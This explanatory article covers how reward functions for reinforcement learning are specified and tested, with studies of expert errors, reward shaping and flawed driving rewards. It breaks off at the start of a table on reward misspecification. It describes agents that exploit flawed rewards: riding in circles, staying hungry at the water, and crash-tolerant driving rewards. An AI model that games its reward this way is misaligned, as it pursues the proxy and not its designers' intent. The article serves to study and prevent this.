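# Why reward functions are hard to specify, and how human feedback helps in reinforcement learning

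## What is a reward function, and when is it correct?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. For a board game the rule is easy to write, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Driving a car or tidying a kitchen has no official score, so a person has to invent one, and the agent learns to maximise that score whether or not it captures what the person meant. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) observes that most research reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made rewards, whereas in a real application the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

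One response is to write better reward functions. Another is to have the agent learn the goal from people's praise, demonstrations, corrections, or choices between two attempts. Both need some account of what makes a reward function correct.

### The basic model

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a next state according to fixed transition probabilities. In a grid world, a common toy setting for this research, the state is the agent's cell and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. A move north might succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the agent where it is. The reward function assigns a number to each step based only on the state, the action and the next state. "Markov" means that neither the transition nor the reward depends on how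 the agent reached its current state.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. One run of the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions along the way. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

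G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the move that enters the goal gives a reward of 10, every other move gives −1, and γ is 0.9. An agent that enters the goal on its third move receives −1, −1 and 10, for a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. If it takes one more move to get there, the return falls to 4.58. Chance may affect the transitions, so the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

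The discount factor γ is part of the goal, because changing it can change which policy is best even when the rewards stay the same. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of an agent at a junction between two loops that it can repeat forever. One loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. The best policy takes the first loop when γ is below 0.5 and the second when γ is above 0.5.

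### The task metric and the training reward

Before writing a reward function, a designer usually has a task metric, which is a measure of success such as collisions per kilometre or games won. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends that the return match the main task metric wherever possible, and that designers keep any reward shaping (extra rewards for intermediate steps, meant to speed up learning) in a separate function.

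It can also make sense to let the reward differ from the metric. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats the choice of reward as an optimisation problem. The problem is defined by an agent with its learning algorithm, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution over environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history. The agent trains on a candidate reward in a sampled environment, and F scores the resulting history. The optimal reward is the candidate whose trained agent has the highest average fitness, and it need not resemble F.

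Their Hungry-Thirsty experiment shows how much the two can differ. The agent lives in a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ends hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. A function that rewarded only not being hungry did very badly. The best one also set the reward for being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) slightly below the reward for being hungry but not thirsty (−0.01). When the penalty for thirst was too large, the agent avoided thirst but ate too little.

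"Optimal" here means optimal for a particular learner with a limited lifetime. A reward for not being hungry is close to perfect as a description of the task, since it is the fitness function. It fails as guidance, because an agent that starts out ignorant gets no sign that water matters until it has managed to drink and then eat. A reward function both defines the task and guides the agent towards it, and the reward values that are best for one purpose may be poor for the other.

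The choice between sparse and dense rewards involves the same tension. A sparse reward gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It is easy to write and hard to get wrong, but until the agent first succeeds, every attempt scores 0, so the agent can't tell which attempts were better. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, for instance for each metre of progress. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the trade-off in current robotics: completion flags match the designer's intent but can be too sparse for efficient learning, while denser substitutes are easier to optimise but may lead the agent to pursue a different goal.

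### Two tests of correctness

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that reward numbers get their meaning only from the preferences they encode, so two reward functions that order behaviour identically mean the same thing. Tripling every reward, for example, leaves the ordering unchanged. Judging a reward function therefore requires comparing orderings, which can be done in a weak or a strong way.

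A reward function passes the best-policy test if the policy with the highest expected return is the one the designer intends. It passes the ranking test if it ranks all trajectories, including bad ones, as the designer would. A reward function that fails either test is misspecified.

A pair of rewards that Knox discusses separates the two tests. The task is to reach a goal cell in as little time as possible, without discounting. One reward function gives −1 for every move. The other gives 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. Take a corridor of seven cells with the goal at the far end and the agent in the third cell, four moves away:

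| Run | Moves | Return at −1 per move | Return at 0 towards the goal, −1 otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Two cells backwards, then to the goal | 8 | −8 | −2 |
| Three bumps into the wall, then to the goal | 7 | −7 | −3 |

Both reward functions make the straight walk best, so both pass the best-policy test. But the second reward function ranks the run with the detour above the run with the bumps because it counts mistakes. The person cares about time, so they would prefer the run with the bumps, which is faster.

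This matters because agents in practice stop learning before they find the best policy, and the order of the imperfect policies then decides which one the designer gets. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) makes a similar objection to judging a reward by its optimal policy alone: when an agent learns while in use, its performance over its whole lifetime counts. Another weakness of the second reward function is that the designer has written the route into it, so it becomes wrong if someone moves the goal, while −1 per move stays correct.

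A full test of a reward function's ranking has to cover gambles between outcomes as well as single trajectories, and for gambles the sizes of the returns matter along with their order. Knox and Muslimani and colleagues both use a driving example with three outcomes: a safe arrival with return 10, a car that stays parked with return 0, and a crash with return −50. This is the order anyone would want. But a policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the parked car's 0. To rank that policy below staying parked, the crash would have to score under −90. If the designer would refuse even one crash in a thousand trips, the crash would have to score under −9,990.

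Muslimani and colleagues turn the ranking test into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some pairs of trajectories, or of gambles over them, and the designer computes how the reward function orders the same pairs. If the two orderings match on P pairs and differ on Q, with no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In the corridor, the second reward function orders two of the three pairs the same way as a person in a hurry, so it scores 1/3. The calculation uses the person's rankings as the standard, so it doesn't need a true reward. In a study with 11 practitioners, they picked rewards that trained good policies 41 per cent more often when they had access to the score. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can use the ranking test in practice.

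### What no single-step reward can express

Using reward functions to specify goals rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a conjecture that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just one fixed policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that a reward of +1 for the action that policy takes and −1 for any other makes the policy optimal. But a designer who could write that reward would already have the policy and would not need to train anything.

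In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. They prove that for each of these, there are environments and tasks that no reward on single steps can express.

Their central example needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a robot passes a pot of soup twice and can add salt or not each time. The soup needs salt exactly once. Let a and b be the rewards for salting and not salting on the first pass, and c and d the same for the second pass. With discount factor γ, the two good runs have returns a + γd and b + γc. The two bad runs, with salt twice or never, have returns a + γc and b + γd. Both pairs add up to the same total, a + b + γ(c + d). If each good run had a higher return than each bad run, the good pair would have a larger total,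 so no choice of the four rewards can rank the runs this way, whatever the discount factor.

Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" in a grid world. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why a Markovian reward can't express this task. Under such a reward, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal in every cell, so a zigzag is optimal too, even though it changes direction.

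In the kitchen example, the reward on the second pass cannot depend on what happened on the first, because the state does not record it. If the state records whether the soup already has salt, a suitable reward is easy to write. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains how reward machines add this kind of record systematically. A small automaton keeps track of the relevant past, such as whether the agent has collected gold before it reaches the market. With that record added to the state, ordinary learning algorithms work again.

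Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward function. People's goals are not random sets of policies, so this is weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into trouble. They also give a fast way to check whether a particular set has a matching reward function. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are its discounted visits to each state and action. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a linear program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that none exist. To use this method, the designer must know the environment and supply the list of good policies. Even if each of two environments has a reward function that works, there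 may not be a single one that works in both.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reward on single steps, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can reproduce a person's preferences over histories and gambles between histories if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern: the person can compare any two options, the comparisons contain no cycles, mixing both options with the same third one does not reverse the preference, and for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. These four guarantee a utility for whole histories. The fifth allows that utility to be divided into rewards for single steps. It requires that putting the same step in front of two possible futures scales the difference in value between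 them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

The soup example violates the fifth axiom. Leaving the pot alone is better than salting it if salt was added on the first pass, but worse if it wasn't. The axiom doesn't allow this reversal, because a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a difference but cannot change its sign.

Some ordinary goals break other axioms. Suppose a courier firm wants the fastest deliveries that keep average fuel use under a limit. It ranks a fast route that exceeds the limit below a slow one that respects it. Now suppose there is a third route that uses very little fuel, and compare two mixtures: a coin toss between the fast route and the third, and a coin toss between the slow route and the third. Both mixtures may meet the limit on average, in which case the firm prefers the one with the fast route. The preference has reversed, which the third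 axiom forbids. The theory also excludes a person who regards two goals as incomparable, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses, because scoring both on a single scale always makes them comparable.

### Recognising good behaviour without scoring it

Most of the trouble with written rewards does not come from these limits. A single-step reward can express the goal of reaching a destination without a crash, but it is still hard to say whether the penalty for a crash should be 50 or 9,990. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark about household robots, that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". Yet almost anyone can say that the parked car did better than the crashed one. Muslimani and colleagues describe a similar situation in applied projects, where the expert in the task can state preferences, constraints and desired outcomes but usually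 cannot write a reward function, so an engineer has to translate.

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward function and the discount from a person's comparisons alone, so the person never has to put a number on an outcome such as a scuffed wall. The algorithm sorts short histories and then searches for the gamble at which the person becomes indifferent. It needs someone who answers every question consistently and can find exact break-even points between gambles, which nobody does. If the person's preferences break the axioms, a single-step reward fitted to their answers will be wrong no matter how many answers they give.

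## Why do experts get rewards wrong even in simple tasks?

Even if nobody can say how much a scuffed wall should count, an engineer still has to choose a number for it. Most engineers work by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change a number and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward function this way. Knox and colleagues found the same method in every paper on autonomous driving that they audited. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still describe it as common among experts.

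Designing a reward by trial and error works only if the designer can tell a good reward from a bad one by watching the agent. Booth and colleagues tested whether experts can do this in a grid world small enough that a computer could find the best policy for any reward a person might write.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

The task was a version of Hungry Thirsty, the grid world from Singh and colleagues in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. This time a run lasted 200 steps, walls blocked some moves, and food and water lay in two randomly chosen corners. As before, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step, and the task metric was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry.

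The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so a complete reward function was four numbers. Here are the task metric written as a reward and the rewards that two of the participants, P23 and P25, wrote:

| State of the agent | Task metric | P23 | P25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
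| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed an in-depth course on it, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and tried to train the agent that would score highest on the task metric. The ten best would earn a $10 bonus. Participants talked aloud as they worked, and an experimenter took notes.

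The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward, using the participant's chosen discount factor, and checked whether it did as well on the task metric as the best policy for that metric. They repeated this for different placements of food and water. 25 of the 30 rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53 per cent) had written a reward that did not encode the task, although they had been shown the metric and could have copied it into the four boxes.

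Of Booth's 30 participants, 29 (97 per cent) shaped the reward in some way. This is understandable, given how badly Singh and colleagues' agents had done with the plain metric. But every algorithm available to Booth's participants could learn from the plain metric, and the extra numbers mostly added new ways to go wrong.

### Good states and good runs

83 per cent of participants chose reward values by asking how good it is to be in each state. One participant, P25, reasoned aloud that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get the maximum reward, that being both was worst and should get −1, and that being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. The best policy under P25's rewards is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the reasoning behind them sounds sensible.

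An agent adds up rewards over a whole run rather than comparing states one at a time, so a mildly good state that it can occupy forever may be worth more than an excellent state that takes effort to reach. Only about 30 per cent of the participants said anything that took this into account. Non-experts who train agents with praise show the same short-sightedness.

P23's reward shows how small the margin can be. Its values look harmless: −0.05 per step for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having one need met, and 1 for both. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry and rarely thirsty, so it earns at most 0.5 per step. We can estimate whether leaving for food is worthwhile by using rough averages and ignoring the discount. Thirst takes about ten steps to return, so we assume the agent walks to the food at 0.5 per step, eats for ten steps at 1 per step, and walks back hungry and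 thirsty at −0.05 per step.

- With the food 3 steps away, the trip earns 1.5 + 10 − 0.15 = 11.35 over 16 steps, or about 0.7 per step.
- With the food 9 steps away, it earns 4.5 + 10 − 0.45 = 14.05 over 28 steps, or about 0.5 per step.

In the 4×4 version of the grid, food and water are between three and nine steps apart. The trip is clearly worth making at three steps but is no better than staying put at nine. This estimate overstates the trip's value, because thirst can also return on the way to the food. Over nine steps, the probability of this is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 per cent, and the agent then has to turn back without eating. Allowing for those failed trips, the average reward falls to roughly 0.4 per step, so the best policy is to stay at the water and remain hungry. With food three steps away, failed trips are rarer and the average stays near 0.67.

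The same four reward values therefore produce the intended behavior in one layout but not in the other. A designer who trained the agent only in the easy layout would see it fetch food as intended and have no reason to change them. The task metric avoids this problem because staying at the water earns 0 however far away the food is.

P23 was among the minority of participants who thought about how reward accumulates. Booth and colleagues quote P23's warning that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect reward at the water and never look for food. Yet the reward P23 submitted gives that state 0.5. Avoiding the trap requires both knowing about it and doing arithmetic like that above for every layout.

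### Rewards that suit one learner

A second weakness of trial and error is that the designer judges each reward by the agent it produces, and that agent also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it beats some alternative under the conditions the designer tried but loses to that alternative across a wider range.

To measure how strongly a reward's success depends on the learner, the researchers built 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by filling the four boxes with values between −1 and 1, leaving out combinations that plainly favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. They then changed one setting, trained again, and ranked the reward functions by task metric in both cases. They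 compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, the statistic behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A correlation of 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
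| Algorithm (six pairings) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that if one reward function beats another at the first setting, it also wins at the second only about 53 or 54% of the time. Knowing which reward function worked best for one learner therefore told the researchers almost nothing about which would work best for another.

Some of the disagreement between rankings under different discount factors has nothing to do with the learner, because the discount factor is part of the goal. The learning rate doesn't change the goal, only how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, so the 0.11 correlation in that row is cleaner evidence. Random variation between training runs also pushes such correlations towards zero. To rule out luck in the most extreme cases, Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 more agents per setting. One reward function gave −1 in every state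 except the one with neither hunger nor thirst, which got 0.1. Agents trained with it spent between 5,000 and 20,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 when it was 0.8.

The researchers compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks, DDQN, PPO and A2C. Because deep-learning agents take much longer to train, they used only 107 reward functions for this comparison, all written by participants during their sessions. One reward function averaged 232,055 hunger-free steps out of a million with DDQN and 107 steps with A2C. When the researchers repeated the test with 30 runs, the gap was smaller but still clear. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the plain task metric.

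The participants' own choices followed the same pattern. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and dropped did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the three deep-learning algorithms. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because the researchers set a low threshold for "clearly better" (20,000 steps out of a million) and a participant counted as overfitting if the difference reached it with any of the three algorithms. Some differences were large, though. P20 tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one with much larger reward values that scored 1,031.

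Overfitting also undermines research that compares algorithms. If an engineer tuned the reward while working with algorithm A, then A may outperform B on that reward because of the tuning. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that states the task and is used for evaluation, and another that aids training and that the engineer may adjust like any other setting.

### Hints that leave the goal unchanged

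Designers sometimes add extra rewards to speed up learning, but these can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that has to travel along four positions in a row to reach a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the next position towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. With no discounting, the bicycle can collect more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

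Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without punishing it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned for moving closer. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. A move from s to s′ then earns an additional reward:

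F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, the four positions could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal could also have a potential of 9. With no discounting (γ = 1), a move forward still gains an added reward of 3, but a move back now loses 3. The added rewards for going forward and back again cancel out, so the two wasted moves lose 2 in total, as they did before the designer added anything.

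The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. Adding up the extra rewards from a starting state s₀, with the usual discounting, gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each bracket subtracts the first term of the one before it, so only −Φ(s₀) and a final term remain. In a run that never ends, discounting shrinks the final term to zero. Runs that end need the same potential at every end point, usually 0, so that the final term doesn't favour one ending over another. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

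Both tests of correctness from the previous section therefore give the same result with or without the extra reward. Muslimani and colleagues proved this for the ranking of trajectories and gambles, provided the options share the same starting state or the same odds of each starting state. Without that condition, some potential will reverse a preference.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in some environments. A designer therefore has to know the particular environment to show that such an addition is safe. Nearly all of Booth's participants shaped their rewards, yet 14 ended up with correct ones because their additions happened to be harmless in this grid. The course notes *Reward Shaping* describe later work that weakens the assumptions behind the converse and extends the method to potentials that change over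 time.

In Hungry Thirsty, a designer who wanted to steer the agent toward water could set Φ to 0.5 when the agent is not thirsty and to 0 when it is. The agent then gains about 0.5 when it quenches its thirst and loses 0.5 when thirst returns. Staying at the water earns nothing extra. P23's reward, by contrast, gives 0.5 on every step without thirst, whether or not the agent does anything useful. The participants could not have entered the safe version, because its reward depends on the change from one state to the next, and the four boxes only let them assign a fixed number to each state.

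How much a potential helps depends on how well the designer estimates its ideal value, which is the return the agent can still earn from a state under the best policy. Nobody knows this return in advance, but a rough estimate can be good enough. In a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, one natural estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

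*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial value estimates. Given the same experience, a Q-learner with the extra rewards makes exactly the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). The two also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing their estimates, as nearly all Q-learners do. A poor potential can therefore act like initial estimates that are too pessimistic, which can make the search for the goal take exponentially long, even though the best policy stays the same.

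The theorem has influenced practice less than its age would suggest. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most studies of the method have used grid worlds and other small systems, and robotics has mostly relied on ordinary shaping. The theorem also doesn't help a designer whose basic reward is wrong, because it preserves the goal whether or not that goal is correct.

### Checking the numbers against a person's judgement

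Designers need something to compare a reward with if they are to catch a mistaken goal. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gives them this. In a direct follow-up to Booth's study, Muslimani and colleagues used it to help 11 practitioners choose between reward functions that Booth's participants had written, along with rescaled versions. Practitioners who saw only the numbers picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With the coefficient beside each reward, the figure rose to 93 per cent.

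Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 other practitioners to design a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. The reward was a weighted sum of eight features, and the participants chose the weights. One of the researchers played the domain expert and picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return for both clips in every pair, so they could check whether the expert's choice had the higher return. Six of the 11 also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

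Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the pad in 63 per cent of test landings for the group with the coefficient and 20 per cent for the group without it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it rests on very few people. The group without the coefficient had only five, and its standard error was 0.20, the same as its mean. Since success rates lie between 0 and 1, this is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more successful reward in that group would have narrowed the gap considerably. Results in the other group also varied widely, with a standard error of 0.18.

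People who had the coefficient reported about 30 per cent less mental workload, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The coefficient measures how far off the weights are, but designers still have to find out which weight is wrong.

The coefficient also depends on which trajectories the person ranks. In Hungry Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 varied trajectories gave nearly the same scores as 1,200. However, a set drawn only from the easy layout could give P23's reward a high score despite its problem. When researchers already have a true reward, they don't need a person to rank trajectories. For example, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the coefficient to grade learned rewards on 500 trajectories at a time.

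Shi and Knox try to prevent these errors before the designer chooses any reward values. In their procedure, the designer first lists everything they want, then asks why each item matters. A driver who wants to avoid traffic and roadworks really wants to save time, so the reward includes travel time instead of traffic. The same question would have helped in Hungry Thirsty. The agent needs to quench its thirst only so that it can eat, so thirst comes off the list, leaving only the task metric.

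The designer picks a small set of measurable outcomes and sets their weights by comparing pairs of invented runs, such as a slow, cheap trip and a fast, expensive one. Each answer rules out a large share of the remaining possible weights, so the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of outcomes. This guarantee assumes that a weighted sum of those outcomes can express what the designer wants and that the designer's answers are consistent with that sum.

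### Are goals easier to state than rewards?

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without training do better when they state a goal in plain terms instead of specifying rewards, and found little support for the idea. The idea seems natural because experts set rewards badly even with only four numbers to choose, and people without training could be expected to do worse.

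Most of the participants, who were recruited online, had never taken a course on AI. Each person watched a video of a robot or vehicle doing a task, such as a robot carrying a suitcase across a room, and then described the objective in two ways. To specify a goal, they ticked the facts that should be true at the end. To specify a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for leaving while holding the suitcase. The main study used three tasks, each with six or seven facts and four or five actions. Two smaller follow-up studies changed the presentation.

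| Version | Participants | Answers per method | Wrong goals | Wrong rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 82% | 53% |
| Videos also show when a fact stops being true | 5 | 15 | 27% | 33% |
| One task, points for facts alone | 15 | 15 | 33% | 33% |

The error rate for goals was high in the main study because people listed facts that were true only in the middle of the video, such as the robot holding a suitcase it had put down by the end. That made the goal impossible to satisfy, whereas giving points for an intermediate step can be harmless in a reward. When the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, errors with goals fell to 27 per cent, leaving a difference of one answer out of 15 between goals and rewards in that version.

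In the main study, participants took 149 seconds on average to write a reward and 82 seconds to state a goal, and 87 per cent found goals easier. They were confident in goals, but accuracy was similar for both methods. When other participants saw a finished goal or reward and had to pick the matching behaviour from three videos, they were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards.

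The matching figures of 53 per cent do not show that novices write rewards as well as experts, because the two studies used different tests and tasks. Rani and colleagues counted a reward as correct if its best policy could reproduce the behaviour in the video from one starting point. Booth and colleagues required the reward to work wherever the food and water were. Judged on the easy layout alone, 83 per cent of their experts succeeded. The novices' tasks also had no chance events and no loops in which an agent could get stuck. Both contributed to the failure of P23's reward, because thirst might return on a long walk and the agent could earn 0.5 per step by never setting out.

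## What happens when an agent optimises a flawed reward?

In Hungry Thirsty, a wrong reward leaves a simulated agent standing by the water. Knox and colleagues looked for the same kind of error in published reward functions for self-driving cars.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Their audit covered 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. In 13 of them, the reward included shaping, which means that it encouraged particular ways of driving rather than measuring how well the drive went. Some designers rewarded the agent for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other cars. Others penalised it for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or steering anything but straight. Each of these rewards encourages the wrong behaviour in some situations. For instance, an agent penalised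 for changing lanes has an incentive not to move over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers in detail. Eight used shaping, and none of the eight discussed whether it left the goal unchanged.

For nine of the ten reward functions, the researchers could estimate the return of two simple trajectories. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Under seven of the nine, the trajectory that ends in a crash had the higher return.

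The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can give a car that crashes a higher score than one that stays parked. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the agent gains 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It loses 2 points for swerving fully out of its lane and 0.00002 for wrecking the car completely. On a one-kilometre route, a car that swerves out of its lane and crashes at the halfway mark at 60 km/h earns about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car earns 0. The penalty for the wreck would have to be more than 501 points for the parked car to score higher.

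### How much risk does a reward allow?

The other two reward functions rank the crash below the parked car, but they may still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated the point at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. A policy that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes has an expected return of p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash). Setting this equal to G(parked) and solving for p gives

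p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash))

A policy scores higher than a parked car if its probability of arriving is above p, so p is the minimum safety at which the reward favours driving.

One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing a road junction. The agent loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes four seconds, or 20 time steps:

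- A successful crossing returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway across returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −1.

This makes p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. An agent that crashed on about one crossing in six would score as well as one that never set out.

To convert this to a distance, we divide p by 1 − p, which gives 5.06 successful crossings per crash. Adding the half crossing that ended in the crash makes 5.56 crossings, or 0.11 kilometres per collision at 20 metres each. The stricter of the two rewards, from a 2019 paper on driving through crowds, works out at about one kilometre per collision.

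For comparison, the researchers estimated how far a drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives between collisions reported to the police. They took the figure for that age group and applied a 37-fold increase in risk for alcohol. Even that driver travels about 2,000 times as far between collisions as the stricter reward requires. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that.

The comparison is rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds for several papers, a simulator may count minor collisions that nobody would report to the police, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. But these problems are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

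Knox and colleagues themselves give a practical argument for lenient penalties. Suppose the designer of the junction task would accept at most one crash in 100,000 crossings. The return for a crash would then have to be about −180,000 instead of −10.1. An agent that crashes often early in training would learn, correctly, that it should not be driving. It might then stop moving and never gain the experience it needs to improve.

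Knox and colleagues answer that a penalty chosen for this reason depends on how well the agent currently drives, while the harm a crash does to people doesn't. As the agent improves, a penalty once large enough to discourage crashes becomes too small. They would keep the true penalty in the task's reward and either start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its true value during training. They did not test whether this is enough in practice.

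They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that a designer doesn't have to invent weights. Some prices already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when weighing small reductions in the risk of death.

The audit found no blatantly catastrophic loophole in any trained car's behaviour. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers working by trial and error would have noticed one and adjusted the reward. Trial and error works as a safeguard only for flaws the agent can exploit while the designer is watching.

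### More capable agents, lower true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when increasingly capable agents optimise a flawed reward. They used four simulations: road traffic, restrictions during a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they chose one reward to treat as the true one and wrote flawed versions of it, making nine flawed rewards in total. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, made the neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger, and measured how much true reward the agents earned at each size.

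The flawed rewards contain three kinds of error. A reward with the wrong weights measures the right things but gives one of them too little importance. A reward with the wrong concept measures something other than what the designer cares about. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing in only part of the area or period that matters.

| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Kind of error | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
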